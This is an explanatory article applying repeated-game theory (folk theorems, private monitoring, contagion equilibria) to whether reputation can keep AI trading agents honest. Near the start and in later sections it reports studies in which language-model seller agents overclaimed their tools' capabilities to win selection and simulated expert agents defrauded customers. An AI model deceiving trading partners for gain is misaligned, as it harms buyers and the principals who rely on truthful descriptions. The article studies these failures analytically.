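# Can reputation alone keep AI agents honest when monitoring is private and noisy?

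## Honesty as a move in a repeated game

In game theory, an agent has a reputation when its past conduct affects how later partners treat it. Reputation can stand in for courts and contracts. A merchant who could cheat a stranger today may deal honestly because future customers would hear about the cheating. Economists have studied this mechanism among village lenders, medieval traders and eBay sellers. It may also matter for AI agents, programs built on language models that buy, sell and negotiate for a person or a firm, often with partners they will never meet again. Folk theorems show that patient agents can keep one another honest without outside help, but anti-folk theorems give conditions under which they cannot. Whether reputation works depends largely on what each agent sees of the others' conduct and how reliable that information is.

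In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind from real data-collection tools for Amazon and Instagram. Seller agents wrote the tools' descriptions, and buyer agents picked a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which questions each one could answer. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often. With all five language models tested, the descriptions came to promise data fields that the tools returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. With one model, the descriptions became so exaggerated that buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, and the share of Amazon questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what a random pick would give. Buyers saw no seller names or track records, so sellers had no reputation to lose.

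### One meeting

Two agents each sell the other a service and describe it beforehand. Each can describe its service truthfully (honest, C) or overstate it (dishonest, D). The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner honest (C) | Partner dishonest (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest (C)** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1 + g |
| **Dishonest (D)** | 1 + g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

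Here g > 0 is the extra payoff from cheating an honest partner, and ℓ > 0 is the loss from being honest with a cheat. This is the form of the prisoner's dilemma that Wolitzky (2022) uses in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the field. An agent does better by cheating whatever its partner does. It gets 1 + g instead of 1 against an honest partner, and 0 instead of −ℓ against a cheat. Wolitzky also assumes g < 1 + ℓ, so that the two agents' total payoff is lower when one cheats the other than when both are honest.

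A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the two agents meet once, the only equilibrium is for both to be dishonest, and each gets 0 when both could have had 1.

### Two partners who see everything

In the repeated game, the same two agents meet again and again, and each sees exactly what the other did. A payoff in the next meeting counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A payoff two meetings ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on. A strategy is now a plan that specifies a move for every history the agent might have seen.

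Suppose both follow this plan: be honest as long as nobody has cheated, and be dishonest forever once somebody has. An agent that keeps to it earns 1 in every meeting, for a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats earns 1 + g at once and 0 from then on. Honesty is the better choice when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, that is, when δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

For g = 0.5 the threshold is one third. This is low: an agent meets it by expecting an average of only 1.5 dealings, counting the present one. A stronger temptation raises the threshold. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 after rescaling, for which δ must reach one half. The victim's loss ℓ does not affect the threshold, because the cheat does not bear it.

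The threat is also credible. Once someone has cheated, permanent dishonesty on both sides is an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by backing out of the punishment. Game theorists call a plan that remains an equilibrium after every possible history subgame perfect. The full folk theorem covers far more than mutual honesty. With perfect observation and enough patience, players can sustain essentially any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the worst the others can impose, which is 0 in this game. Wolitzky points out that the δ required for the simple plan above does not depend on the number of players, provided everyone sees everything.

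The theorem shows only that honesty is possible. Always cheating is also an equilibrium, at any δ, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a population to reach the better outcome. The argument also requires that the agents not know which meeting will be their last. If both knew, they would cheat in that meeting because cheating could no longer be punished. They would then cheat in the meeting before it, since honesty there could not change what happened in the last one, and so on back to the first.

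### Who sees what

The threshold is so low because every player sees every move. Game theorists call this perfect monitoring and distinguish it from two other cases. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of what happened, though it may be misleading. Private monitoring covers the remaining cases, where each player has its own information about past conduct and may not have seen what others have.

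In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed that the folk theorem can hold even when public signals are noisy, provided players can use the signals to tell one player's cheating from another's. Signals that carry very little information can still suffice if δ is high, because a large change in future payoffs can make up for weak evidence. Public signals also help because all players learn at the same time that a punishment has begun.

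Private monitoring removes that coordination. An agent that sees what looks like cheating does not know whether its partner or anyone else saw it too. Kandori's *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) traces the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of shared information and lists trade in goods of uncertain quality among the applications. People can cope with private monitoring at least some of the time. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects sustained cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring, though with different strategies in each. AI agents that trade with strangers and keep only their own logs have private monitoring unless someone builds a channel between them.

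### A market of a million agents

The running example is a market of N = 1,000,000 agents. In each period, every agent plays the game above with a randomly chosen partner, with g = 0.5 and a discount factor of δ = 0.999. If δ reflects only the chance of staying in the market for another period, an agent can expect about 1,000 dealings in total. A dealing in which both sides are honest is recorded as a success with probability p = 0.9, so an agent that never cheats and never meets a cheater still collects about 100 failures over that time.

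Two fixed partners with δ = 0.999 would be far above the threshold of one third. Here, a cheated agent has only a one in 999,999 chance of meeting the cheater again in any given period. Even if it recognised the cheater and never dealt honestly with it again, the cheater's expected loss would be δ/(1 − δ) divided by 999,999, or about 0.001, compared with a gain of 0.5 from cheating. The victim's own retaliation is too weak by a factor of 500, so the punishment has to come from agents that had no part in the original dealing. The theory of random matching addresses whether this is possible among anonymous strangers.

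Many of the results relevant to this market are limit theorems, which describe what happens as N grows without bound or as δ approaches 1. For a million agents and δ = 0.999, they give orders of magnitude but not exact thresholds.

### When only the seller can cheat

In many trades only one side has anything to misdescribe. Economists model this with the product choice game, in which a seller decides whether to deliver what it promised and a buyer decides, without seeing that choice, whether to trust. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, use these payoffs, with the seller's first:

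| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller honest** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Seller dishonest** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In their version, trusting means buying the high-priced product and not trusting means buying the low-priced one. Halving the seller's payoffs again gives a temptation of g = 0.5. This is in line with at least one simulated market of language-model agents, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026). A seller there earns $4 by honestly listing a high-quality product and $6, or 50% more, by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. The deceived buyer loses $4.

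The seller's calculation barely changes. If every buyer knows the seller's full history and stops trusting after a single lie, honesty is the seller's best choice when δ is at least 1/3, even if no buyer ever returns. The punisher's incentives do change. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim that turns dishonest gains immediately, whoever its next partner is. A buyer that withholds trust from an honest seller gets 1 instead of 2, so it wants to withhold trust only if it thinks the seller is at least as likely to cheat as to be honest. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) gives a general form in which the buyer trusts whenever the probability of honesty exceeds some number x between 0 and 1. In a large market, a buyer that has been cheated once and can't recognise the culprit still has good reason to trust the next seller, which makes collective punishment harder to organise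 than in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Late lies, hidden lies and honest mistakes

The basic model simplifies honesty by treating it as a move whose result the other agent knows by their next meeting. A buyer can take much longer to discover that a service was falsely described, since it may not need the missing feature for weeks.

Delay by itself does limited damage. In the earlier case of two fixed partners, suppose a liar can collect 1 + g in each of k meetings before the first lie is detected and punishment starts. Honesty is then worthwhile when δᵏ ≥ g/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.989 when k = 100, compared with one third when k = 1. At δ = 0.999, lies could stay hidden for nearly 1,100 meetings before cheating became worthwhile. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to any fixed, finite delay, including delays that differ from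 pair to pair.

If each lie has a chance q of being found out at once and otherwise stays hidden for good, honesty is in the interest of two fixed partners when q × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g. At δ = 0.999 and g = 0.5, catching about one lie in 2,000 is enough, assuming that nobody ever mistakes an honest agent for a liar. At q = 0, no amount of patience helps. Credence goods, such as repairs or medical advice, come close to this case because buyers cannot judge even afterwards whether they needed what they paid for. In the simulated credence markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), expert agents got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the customer agents chose mostly by price.

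Conversely, an honest agent can turn out to be wrong. Tang and colleagues could separate lies from errors because they assessed claims in two ways. Each seller agent had received a sample of its tool's real output, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the sample lacked the promised field. They counted a claim as overclaimed if the tool returned that field for fewer than half of the targets, whatever the sample contained. A seller may therefore honestly promise a field that appears in its sample but that the tool seldom delivers, or promise one it has no evidence for and happen to be right. In the last round, descriptions by Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers contained 4.7 unsupported claims each on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, against at most 0.8 for any of the other four models.

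A buyer in an ordinary market has neither measure. It sees only that its question went unanswered. A reputation built from such outcomes tracks accuracy rather than honesty, so it penalises honest agents who are unlucky and misses lies that happen to turn out right. In the running example, p = 0.9 represents this gap, but its size in practice has to be measured.

### Who is the player?

The theory assumes that the player who acts now is the one who suffers for it later. With a human merchant, it is obvious who that player is. With an AI agent, it could be, among others, the running instance that writes the description, the model of which that instance is one of perhaps thousands of copies, or the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent and bears its gains and losses.

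In Pei's game, the seller is indifferent between a payoff now and the same payoff next period, and δ is the probability that the game continues. This reading suits software. An agent that makes a deal every minute has almost no reason to value a payoff less because it comes a minute later, so δ is almost entirely the probability that the agent will still be in the market, under the same name, for the next deal. If δ = 0.999, the agent can expect to stay for 1,000 deals, which take about 17 hours at one deal a minute and almost three years at one deal a day.

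An instance that closes after a single deal has a δ of zero, so no threat about the future can influence it. The sellers in *Toolflation* were close to this, since each round began in a new session with no memory of the last, though the vendor behind them would still be there the next day. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) note that an agent may have no unique future continuation, or may not regard its continuations as specially related to itself. They add that repeated dealing will sustain less cooperation if agents don't care about their continuations' reputation.

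*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an example of identical twins to show what can happen when the wrong agent is punished. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. It is worse if each twin is content so long as one of them prospers, because Anna will then willingly take the punishment while Betty continues to misbehave. A bad reputation attached to one of many interchangeable AI copies could fail to deter misconduct in the same way.

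The operator fits the theory best because it lasts, collects the money and bears any loss of customers, and the running example treats operators as the players. But Arbel and colleagues argue that the people behind an agent often cannot predict or supervise its decisions, much as a retailer cannot watch every employee. The operator's reputation then disciplines the agent only as far as the operator can shape the agent's behavior by choosing its model, instructions and checks.

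The evidence on whether the agents themselves respond to δ is mixed. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini grew less forgiving as the chance that the game would end after each round rose from 10% to 25%, and it defected unconditionally at 75%. A 75% chance of ending means δ = 0.25, which is below the threshold of one third for g = 0.5. OpenAI's model moved the other way and cooperated unconditionally at 75%, which self-interest does not justify. Perrault and Wilder tested newer models in a simulated economy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to their counterparts when told that future partners would see their record, while Claude Fable 5.1 was generous from the outset and hardly changed. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing affects all such results.

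### What "reputation alone" leaves out

In a system that relies on reputation alone, a cheat can be punished only through its future dealings. Partners may refuse to trade with it or treat it dishonestly in return, and they may tell others what they know. Such a system can include ratings or a body that announces who cheated, because both supply information and leave the punishing to the partners. Wolitzky distinguishes institutions that send a message everyone can act on from enforcers with punishments of their own, such as police. A system that relies on reputation alone has no such enforcers, no courts that award damages and no deposits that a cheat forfeits.

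A deposit shows how much the exclusion matters. Suppose each agent deposits 0.6, which a reliable judge gives to the partner if the agent cheats. Cheating an honest partner now yields 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, less than the 1 from honesty, so even an agent with δ = 0 and no memory stays honest with an honest partner. Tewolde and colleagues compared ways of getting language models to cooperate and found that third-party mediators that play on the players' behalf and binding contracts for payments between players worked best. The cooperation that came from repetition fell sharply once partners varied.

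The judge, however, has to find out who cheated, which is hard when evidence is private and noisy. Courts also cost too much for small trades between distant parties; on eBay, according to Wolitzky, the legal system intervenes only in the most egregious cases. The theory of reputation is about agents that would cheat if they gained from it, since agents trained to be honest whatever the incentives, as Fable 5.1's generosity in the simulated economy might suggest, need no threat.

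## Why private signals undermine simple punishment

Two agents that see everything the other does can keep each other honest with grim trigger, the strategy of being honest until somebody cheats and dishonest forever after. If each agent has only its own imperfect record of the other's conduct, this strategy can fail, however rare the errors are, because the agent that is supposed to punish prefers not to.

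### What one failure tells an agent

Suppose two agents deal with each other in every period, and each privately records a success or a failure. An honest partner produces a success with probability p, a dishonest partner produces a failure with probability p, and the errors in the two records are independent. Let p be 0.99 at first, so that errors are one-tenth as common as in the running example, with g = 0.5, ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.999.

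Both agents follow grim trigger, and Agent 1 records a failure after the first dealing. Grim trigger required Agent 2 to be honest in that dealing, so the failure must be an error. Agent 1 was honest too, so there is a 99% chance that Agent 2 recorded a success and will be honest again. If Agent 1 now turns dishonest, it collects 1.5 once, and Agent 2 almost surely records a failure, which ends their cooperation. If Agent 1 instead acts as if it had recorded a success, it can expect a total of about 48.

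A failure that Agent 1 records after the second dealing is more ambiguous. There is a 1% chance that Agent 2 recorded a false failure the first time and has begun to punish. There is also a 1% chance that Agent 1's own record is false, so the two explanations are equally likely. Ignoring the failure is still much better for Agent 1.

| Failure recorded | Chance that it is an error | Payoff from punishing | Payoff from ignoring it |
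|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.99, after the first dealing | 100% | 1.5 | 48 |
| p = 0.99, after the second dealing | 50% | 0.75 | 24 |
| p = 0.9, after the first dealing | 100% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| p = 0.9, after the second dealing | 50% | 0.75 | 2.3 |

If neither agent acts on a failure, cheating goes unpunished and both will cheat from the start, so grim trigger is not an equilibrium here. It would also be wasteful if agents did follow it, because false failures would end honesty early. With p = 0.99, about one dealing in 50 produces a false failure in at least one of the two records, so honesty would last about 50 dealings out of an expected 1,000. With p = 0.9, it would last about five.

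A shared record avoids the problem, even though it may be just as inaccurate. If it wrongly showed a failure, both agents would know that it was an error, but each would expect the other to punish by being dishonest, and the best response to that is to be dishonest too.

*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) shows how much it matters whether both sides see the same signals. Two traders, one with lychees and one with mangoes, meet twice. Each can send good fruit, send bad fruit or refuse to trade, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. Swapping bad fruit and not trading are both equilibria of a single meeting, and both traders prefer the swap. They can therefore agree to send good fruit in the first meeting and to swap bad fruit in the second only if good fruit arrived in the first. If both see what arrives at each end, the agreement holds, and the loss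 from punishing accidental spoilage shrinks towards zero as spoilage becomes rare. If each sees only its own delivery and spoilage is independent, a trader who receives bad fruit assumes it spoiled on the way and still wants to trade in the second meeting. No plan without randomisation can then sustain sending good fruit in the first meeting, even if spoilage is extremely rare.

### Cheating a little so that failures mean something

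A failure is evidence of cheating only if the partner might have cheated. Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that under private monitoring "cooperation requires defection". Sekiguchi (1997) used randomisation to get close to full honesty in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma when errors are rare. Bhaskar and Obara (2002) extended the approach to prove a folk theorem for two players.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, describes Bhaskar and Obara's construction, in which each agent randomly picks its strategy at the start. It plays grim trigger with high probability and otherwise always cheats. If the chance that an agent always cheats is 4% and p = 0.99, a failure after the first dealing raises the probability that the partner always cheats to 81%.

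At δ = 0.999 even that is not enough, because the relationship is so valuable that an agent would gamble on the remaining 19%. Bhaskar and Obara therefore split the dealings into n separate games. Dealings 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on form one game, dealings 2, n + 2, 2n + 2 and so on form another, and no game affects the others. The next dealing in the same game is n periods away, so the discount factor within each game is only δⁿ. With n = 1,049 it is 0.35, just above the threshold of one third. An agent then has so little to lose in any one game that it prefers to punish after a failure, even when the odds are 50-50.

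With these numbers, a 4% chance of cheating from the start makes each agent indifferent between the two plans. The average payoff is then about 0.94 per dealing, compared with 1 under full honesty. At p = 0.9, a split into about 800 games with a 12% chance of cheating from the start gives an average of about 0.76.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

Piccione (2002) and Ely and Välimäki (2002) found equilibria in which an agent does not have to work out what its partner has seen. Each agent randomises so that its partner is always indifferent between honesty and cheating. In a simple version for the running example, an honest agent that records a failure turns dishonest with a small probability β, and a dishonest agent that records a success returns to honesty with a small probability α. Otherwise, each agent keeps behaving as before.

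Let Δ be the difference in total future payoff between facing an honest partner and facing a dishonest one. Cheating an honest partner gains g at once. It also raises the chance of a recorded failure from 1 − p to p, and so raises the chance of losing Δ by β(2p − 1). Gain and loss balance when

g = δ × Δ × β × (2p − 1).

The same reasoning for a dishonest partner gives ℓ = δ × Δ × α × (2p − 1). An agent whose partner starts out honest then earns an average per dealing of

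1 − g(1 − p)/(2p − 1).

For p = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94. The required β is about one in 1,400. A false punishment begins about once in 14,000 honest dealings, but an honest partner then needs about 1,500 dealings to win back the agent's honesty.

Agent 1 does better when Agent 2 is honest, but Agent 1's own two moves are always equally good for it. Agent 1 is therefore willing to randomise exactly as the plan requires, whatever it believes. Game theorists call such an equilibrium belief-free. As Heller describes it, an agent's plan would remain a best reply even if the agent secretly learned everything its partner had recorded.

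The loss of 0.0625 does not depend on δ, so greater patience cannot remove it in this version. Piccione, and Ely and Välimäki, both assume almost perfect monitoring to prove their folk theorems. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005) worked out which payoffs belief-free equilibria can reach in general. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, notes that outside the prisoner's dilemma these equilibria cannot reach all the payoffs that a full folk theorem would cover.

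### Judging a partner on a long run of dealings

One in ten honest dealings fails, and each failure lowers the agent's expected future payoff by 0.625, so an honest agent loses 0.0625 per dealing on average. Matsushima (2004) reduced this loss by having agents judge each other on totals over long blocks of dealings.

In Sugaya's account of the scheme, Agent 2 counts successes over a block and compares them with a target slightly above what honesty produces on average. Each success short of the target reduces Agent 1's future payoff by a fixed amount, again 0.625 in the running example. If the target is 92% of dealings, an honest agent ends about two percentage points short and loses 0.0125 per dealing. The target must be above the honest average of 90%, because once the count passes the target, further successes don't raise Agent 1's payoff and it might as well cheat. Agent 1 never sees the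 count, and when errors are independent it can't learn anything about the count from its own record, so it goes on expecting to finish below the target.

That expectation is reliable only in a long block. Over 10,000 dealings, the two-point margin is nearly seven standard deviations, but over 1,000 it is about two. An agent with δ = 0.999 has an expected lifetime of about 1,000 dealings, so the running example is too short for the scheme to work as intended.

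Hörner and Olszewski (2006) used blocks to prove a folk theorem for games in general, provided that monitoring is almost perfect. Their strategies are belief-free only at the start of each block, so within a block agents still have to reason about what others have seen.

Correlated errors cause a further problem. Sugaya compares a block to a year in which each interaction takes a day. By November, an agent may infer from its own record that its partner's count has already passed the target, and start to cheat. Its partner can anticipate this and look for clues in the agent's behavior to what it has inferred. The agent can anticipate that too, and so on indefinitely.

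### Sugaya's general folk theorem

Sugaya's 2011 paper proves that a folk theorem holds in general under private monitoring, for any number of players and without messages or a shared randomising device. Whether it did had been one of the best-known open questions in economic theory for years.

The theorem has three conditions. Each player's feasible payoffs must be able to vary independently of the others'. The signal probabilities must be generic, which rules out only exceptional coincidences. Each player must also have enough possible signals. For two agents with two moves each, the proof requires at least six per agent, so a record of only successes and failures has too few. The version published under the same title, Sugaya (2022), covers two players whose signals can take sufficiently many values.

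Sugaya's proof divides the game into long phases. At the start of each phase, players signal whether they will be generous or harsh. They then review one another over several rounds and finally report what they saw. They communicate only through their moves, which a partner may misread. Because a message may be misread, a player that sees its partner act unexpectedly can attribute this to a garbled message and need not revise its view of what the partner has seen, which breaks the chain of guesses.

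The proof shows that the equilibrium exists, but it would be a strange way to run a market, because agents would have to send messages by being honest or dishonest in agreed patterns. Sugaya sets the length of a review round at (1 − δ)^(−½), which is only 32 dealings when δ = 0.999. An honest agent would average 28.8 successes in such a round, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the averaging the proof relies on would still be rough.

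The theorem also does not carry over to a market of strangers. Wolitzky notes that random matching robustly violates this line of work's conditions on signals. If partners are anonymous, a failure looks the same whichever of the other 999,999 agents caused it, so no amount of data can identify the agent responsible. The folk theorem for anonymous matching needed a separate proof.

### Letting the partners talk

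Public messages are a more natural remedy. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) let players announce what they have privately observed, in some versions after a delay. Everyone hears the same announcements, so everyone knows when a punishment has begun, and the argument used under public monitoring applies again.

But players must be willing to report truthfully. Bhaskar and van Damme show how this can fail in the fruit trade. Suppose a complaint after the first meeting cancels the second, which hurts both traders. A trader who receives bad fruit believes it spoiled on the way, so the trader has nothing to gain by complaining and stays silent. Both traders foresee this silence and send bad fruit from the start.

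Kandori and Matsushima avoid this by making a player's future payoff independent of its own report. It is then indifferent between truth and lies and may as well tell the truth. The evidence against a player has to come from somebody else, so at least three players are needed. As McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, explain, the signals of the remaining players must reveal cheating by either member of any pair and show which of the two it was. (Schemes that pay reporters for the truth are an alternative.)

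Messages also let players rely on less informative signals. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication* (Sugaya, 2012) proves that players who can send public messages can sustain payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium if the signals meet a single condition, called individual full rank. With two possible moves, this condition requires only that honest and dishonest conduct lead to different chances of success, so the success-or-failure record that was too coarse for the general theorem is enough.

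### Do these equilibria survive small changes?

All the repairs except those that use messages require agents to be indifferent between honesty and cheating at some point. An indifferent agent gains nothing by choosing the action the equilibrium requires, and several authors have asked what happens when something disturbs that indifference.

Heller imagines a large population in which more profitable strategies spread. Suppose that everyone plays the belief-free equilibrium and a few agents start cheating in every dealing. Against ordinary agents, the cheats earn as much as ordinary agents do, because cheating is always a best reply. When two cheats meet, each gets 0. An ordinary agent that meets a cheat gets less than 0 on average, because it is sometimes honest and is cheated. The cheats therefore earn more and spread until everyone cheats, at which point no agent gains by being honest.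 The argument also applies to Matsushima's blocks and Sugaya's phases. Bhaskar and Obara's construction is vulnerable too, because its agents choose at random between two plans, one of which is to always cheat. Heller concludes that no existing mechanism gave stable honesty in the prisoner's dilemma when private errors were independent and players could not communicate. This matters for AI agents if operators copy whichever strategy earns the most.

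Small private changes in payoffs provide a different test of an equilibrium. Suppose each agent's payoff from honesty varies slightly from day to day, for reasons its partner cannot see. A formerly indifferent agent now has a definite preference, but its choices can still look random to an outsider. Game theorists say that an equilibrium can be purified if such shocks can replace its randomisation. Heller credits Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (*Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, 2008), among others, with observing that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are easily purified and belief-free equilibria are not. In a belief-free equilibrium, an agent must act differently after a success than after a failure, although its payoffs are the same in both cases. Once shocks determine its choice, it has no reason to consider the record, so the threat of punishment disappears. Pęski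 (2012) showed more broadly that if payoff shocks are smooth, strategies depend on a finite past, and the set of signals is sufficiently rich and connected, players in every equilibrium act as if each period were a one-off.

Uncertainty about δ can have the same effect. The β of one in 1,400 was calculated for δ = 0.999, an expected 1,000 dealings. If the true figure is 1,111 dealings, the same β makes the threat slightly too strong. Each agent then strictly prefers honesty even when it is supposed to punish, so nobody carries out the threat. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that no design avoids this problem if strategies must be optimal at every δ above some level, errors are independent, and every signal can occur after any moves. Under these conditions, the only outcome left in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the product choice game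 between a seller and a buyer, is the one-shot equilibrium in every period. This is perhaps the most practical objection, because an operator seldom knows how long its agent will stay in a market.

The negative results do not rule out cooperation in every case. Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that exactly independent errors are a special case. When two agents' errors are closely correlated, for example because both rely on the same faulty tester, a failure in one record suggests a failure in the other, so punishment is again in the punisher's interest. Kandori (2011) showed that sufficient correlation allows substantial cooperation in an equilibrium where players strictly prefer their prescribed moves, and Heller agrees that this equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

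Sugaya and Takahashi (2010), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied two-player games with two public signals that become very slightly private. Under a regularity condition, no equilibrium based on the public signals is robust to every such change, but the more complex belief-free equilibria survive if δ is high. Heller responds that, given this result, permanent dishonesty seems to be the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that withstands both changes in monitoring and experiments by other players.

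Laboratory evidence offers little support for belief-free equilibria as a description of behaviour. In the formula above, a higher p means a smaller β, so agents should punish a failure less often when their records are more accurate. But in an experiment Heller cites, Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) found that people retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

Communication gives the best answer to the stability objections. Heller argues that the equilibria of Compte and of Kandori and Matsushima are neutrally stable, meaning that newcomers with a different strategy cannot earn more than the existing players. In these equilibria, players strictly prefer their prescribed moves and are indifferent only about what they report. McLean and colleagues remove that indifference too. In their equilibria, any change of move, and any change of message that affects future payoffs,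 lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount, whatever has happened before. They prove a folk theorem for such equilibria under conditions that include requirements on how the players' messages reflect each player's conduct. The players also need a channel on which everyone hears everyone else's message in every period.

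## Strangers without names, and the effect of a few permanent cheats

Public messages can make up for private monitoring, but a market of a million strangers has no channel on which everyone hears everyone else. If its agents also cannot recognise one another, a victim does not know whom to punish and can only treat everybody worse. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that this crude response can keep a whole community honest even when each member knows only its own experience. The early results assume that each agent sees its partner's actions without noise and learns nothing about other dealings.

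### How one lie spreads

Under the contagion strategy, an agent is honest until it sees any dishonesty, its own included, and is then dishonest with everyone. Suppose one agent in the running example lies in the first period. In the second period two agents are dishonest, the liar and its victim. They almost certainly meet two honest partners, so there are four in the third period and eight in the fourth. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, note that the number can at most double each time, since a dishonest agent meets only one partner per period. Growth slows once dishonest agents start meeting one another. After t periods, the share of agents that are still honest is roughly

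e^(−2ᵗ/N).

For N = 1,000,000 this is 99.9% after 10 periods, 35% after 20 and 1.5% after 22. After 24 periods, probably nobody is left. Because of the doubling, the time grows with the logarithm of N, so a market of a billion agents would need only ten more periods.

The liar collects 1 + g = 1.5 from each honest partner it meets until the contagion has reached everyone. In the running example, it can expect to meet about 20 such partners and earn a discounted total of about 29, whereas permanent honesty is worth 1,000. Camera and Gioffré summarise this with a "contact rate", the discounted share of a cheat's future dealings that are with honest partners, which is about 2% here.

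The same reasoning gives the general condition. A cheat does well for about log N periods, which account for roughly (1 − δ) log N of its total payoff. If that fraction is close to zero, cheating is not worthwhile. Wolitzky states the condition as a limit, with contagion an equilibrium when (1 − δ) log N tends to 0. In the running example, (1 − δ) log₂ N is 0.02. Retaliation by the victim alone would work only if (1 − δ)N were small, but it is 1,000. In a market of this size, contagion needs a δ of only about 0.945, which means an agent expects about 18 dealings.

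### Why the first victim may hold back

The threat of contagion deters an agent only if it believes that the victim will really start one. An agent whose partner lies to it in the first period can infer that only two agents are dishonest so far, the liar and itself. If it punishes its next partner, four agents will be dishonest in the period after that, compared with three if it stays honest for one more period. Holding back postpones the general breakdown by about 0.4 periods. That delay is worth about 0.61 to the agent, more than the g = 0.5 it gives up, so it would rather hold back.

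Kandori's theorem avoids this by requiring a large ℓ. An agent that stays honest risks meeting the liar again and losing ℓ, so if ℓ is large enough, the agent will stop being honest. In a market of a million, the chance of meeting the liar again is one in 999,999, so ℓ would have to be about 110,000.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the requirement by making the punishment milder. After each period everyone sees the same random number, which with a fixed probability triggers an amnesty, and all agents return to honesty. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that this probability should make an agent that has seen no dishonesty exactly indifferent between being honest and lying. An agent that has seen dishonesty then strictly prefers to lie, because one more liar does less harm when others are already spreading dishonesty.

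Since an amnesty may end the punishment at any time, it works like a lower discount factor. In the running example, δ times the chance of no amnesty in a period has to equal 0.945, so the chance of an amnesty must be about 5.4% per period. A breakdown then lasts 19 periods on average.

Ellison also showed how to do without the public random number. Agents split their dealings into interleaved games that do not affect one another, as Bhaskar and Obara did for two partners. With 30 such games, the discount factor within each is 0.97, which is inside the range that works here, about 0.945 to 0.988. In that range, the discount factor is high enough that no agent wants to start a contagion and low enough that the first victim wants to spread one.

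### Buyers who would rather go on trusting

In the product choice game, a cheated buyer that cannot recognise the liar would still rather trust its next seller. Withdrawing trust would also make that seller dishonest, which would hurt the buyer later. Deb and González-Díaz prove that plain contagion therefore fails at every δ once there are more than two buyers and two sellers.

The solution is to delay the punishment. Play begins with a long phase of honesty and trust, in which a buyer that meets a liar keeps trusting. In a second, shorter phase, every seller lies on schedule, and buyers trust them anyway. After that, honesty and trust last forever. A buyer that met a liar during the first phase stops trusting when the second phase begins. Trusting a seller in that phase yields −1 and not trusting yields 0, so the buyer loses nothing in the short run by punishing. Any unscheduled move after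 the first phase sets off contagion immediately.

The buyer must also believe that withholding punishment would not prevent trust from collapsing. When it meets a liar, it assumes that the lying began in the first period. A seller that has lied once cannot prevent the later collapse, so it may as well lie to everyone until then. If the first phase is long enough, nearly every buyer will have met this seller, and they will all withdraw their trust together.

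The second phase handles the case where a buyer happens to have met the same liar every time and knows that no other buyer has heard a lie. The liar does not know that it has met the same buyer every time and will still be lying when the third phase starts. The collapse will therefore come whatever the buyer does, so the buyer may as well avoid being cheated until then.

Unlike most of the constructions for two partners without messages, these strategies make agents strictly prefer the moves they are supposed to make, and they still work if δ changes slightly. But they need a lot of time. In a market of 500,000 buyers and 500,000 sellers, a single liar takes about 350,000 dealings to reach half of the buyers and nearly 7 million to reach them all. At δ = 0.999, most agents would leave the market during the first phase, when lies go unpunished, so this particular scheme cannot deter sellers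 from lying in the running example.

### Any outcome, for agents that are patient enough

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed nearly all restrictions on the game. For any fixed N, the full folk theorem holds among anonymous strangers if δ is close enough to 1. The players need only their memories and the ability to count periods, without records, messages or public random numbers.

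Between long stretches of ordinary dealing, the agents use their moves to share what they saw in a few randomly chosen periods. In one possible code, a sender transmits a 1 by being dishonest for T periods and then honest for T periods, and a 0 by reversing the order, while the others stay honest. A receiver that sees dishonesty in both halves, or in neither, detects an error.

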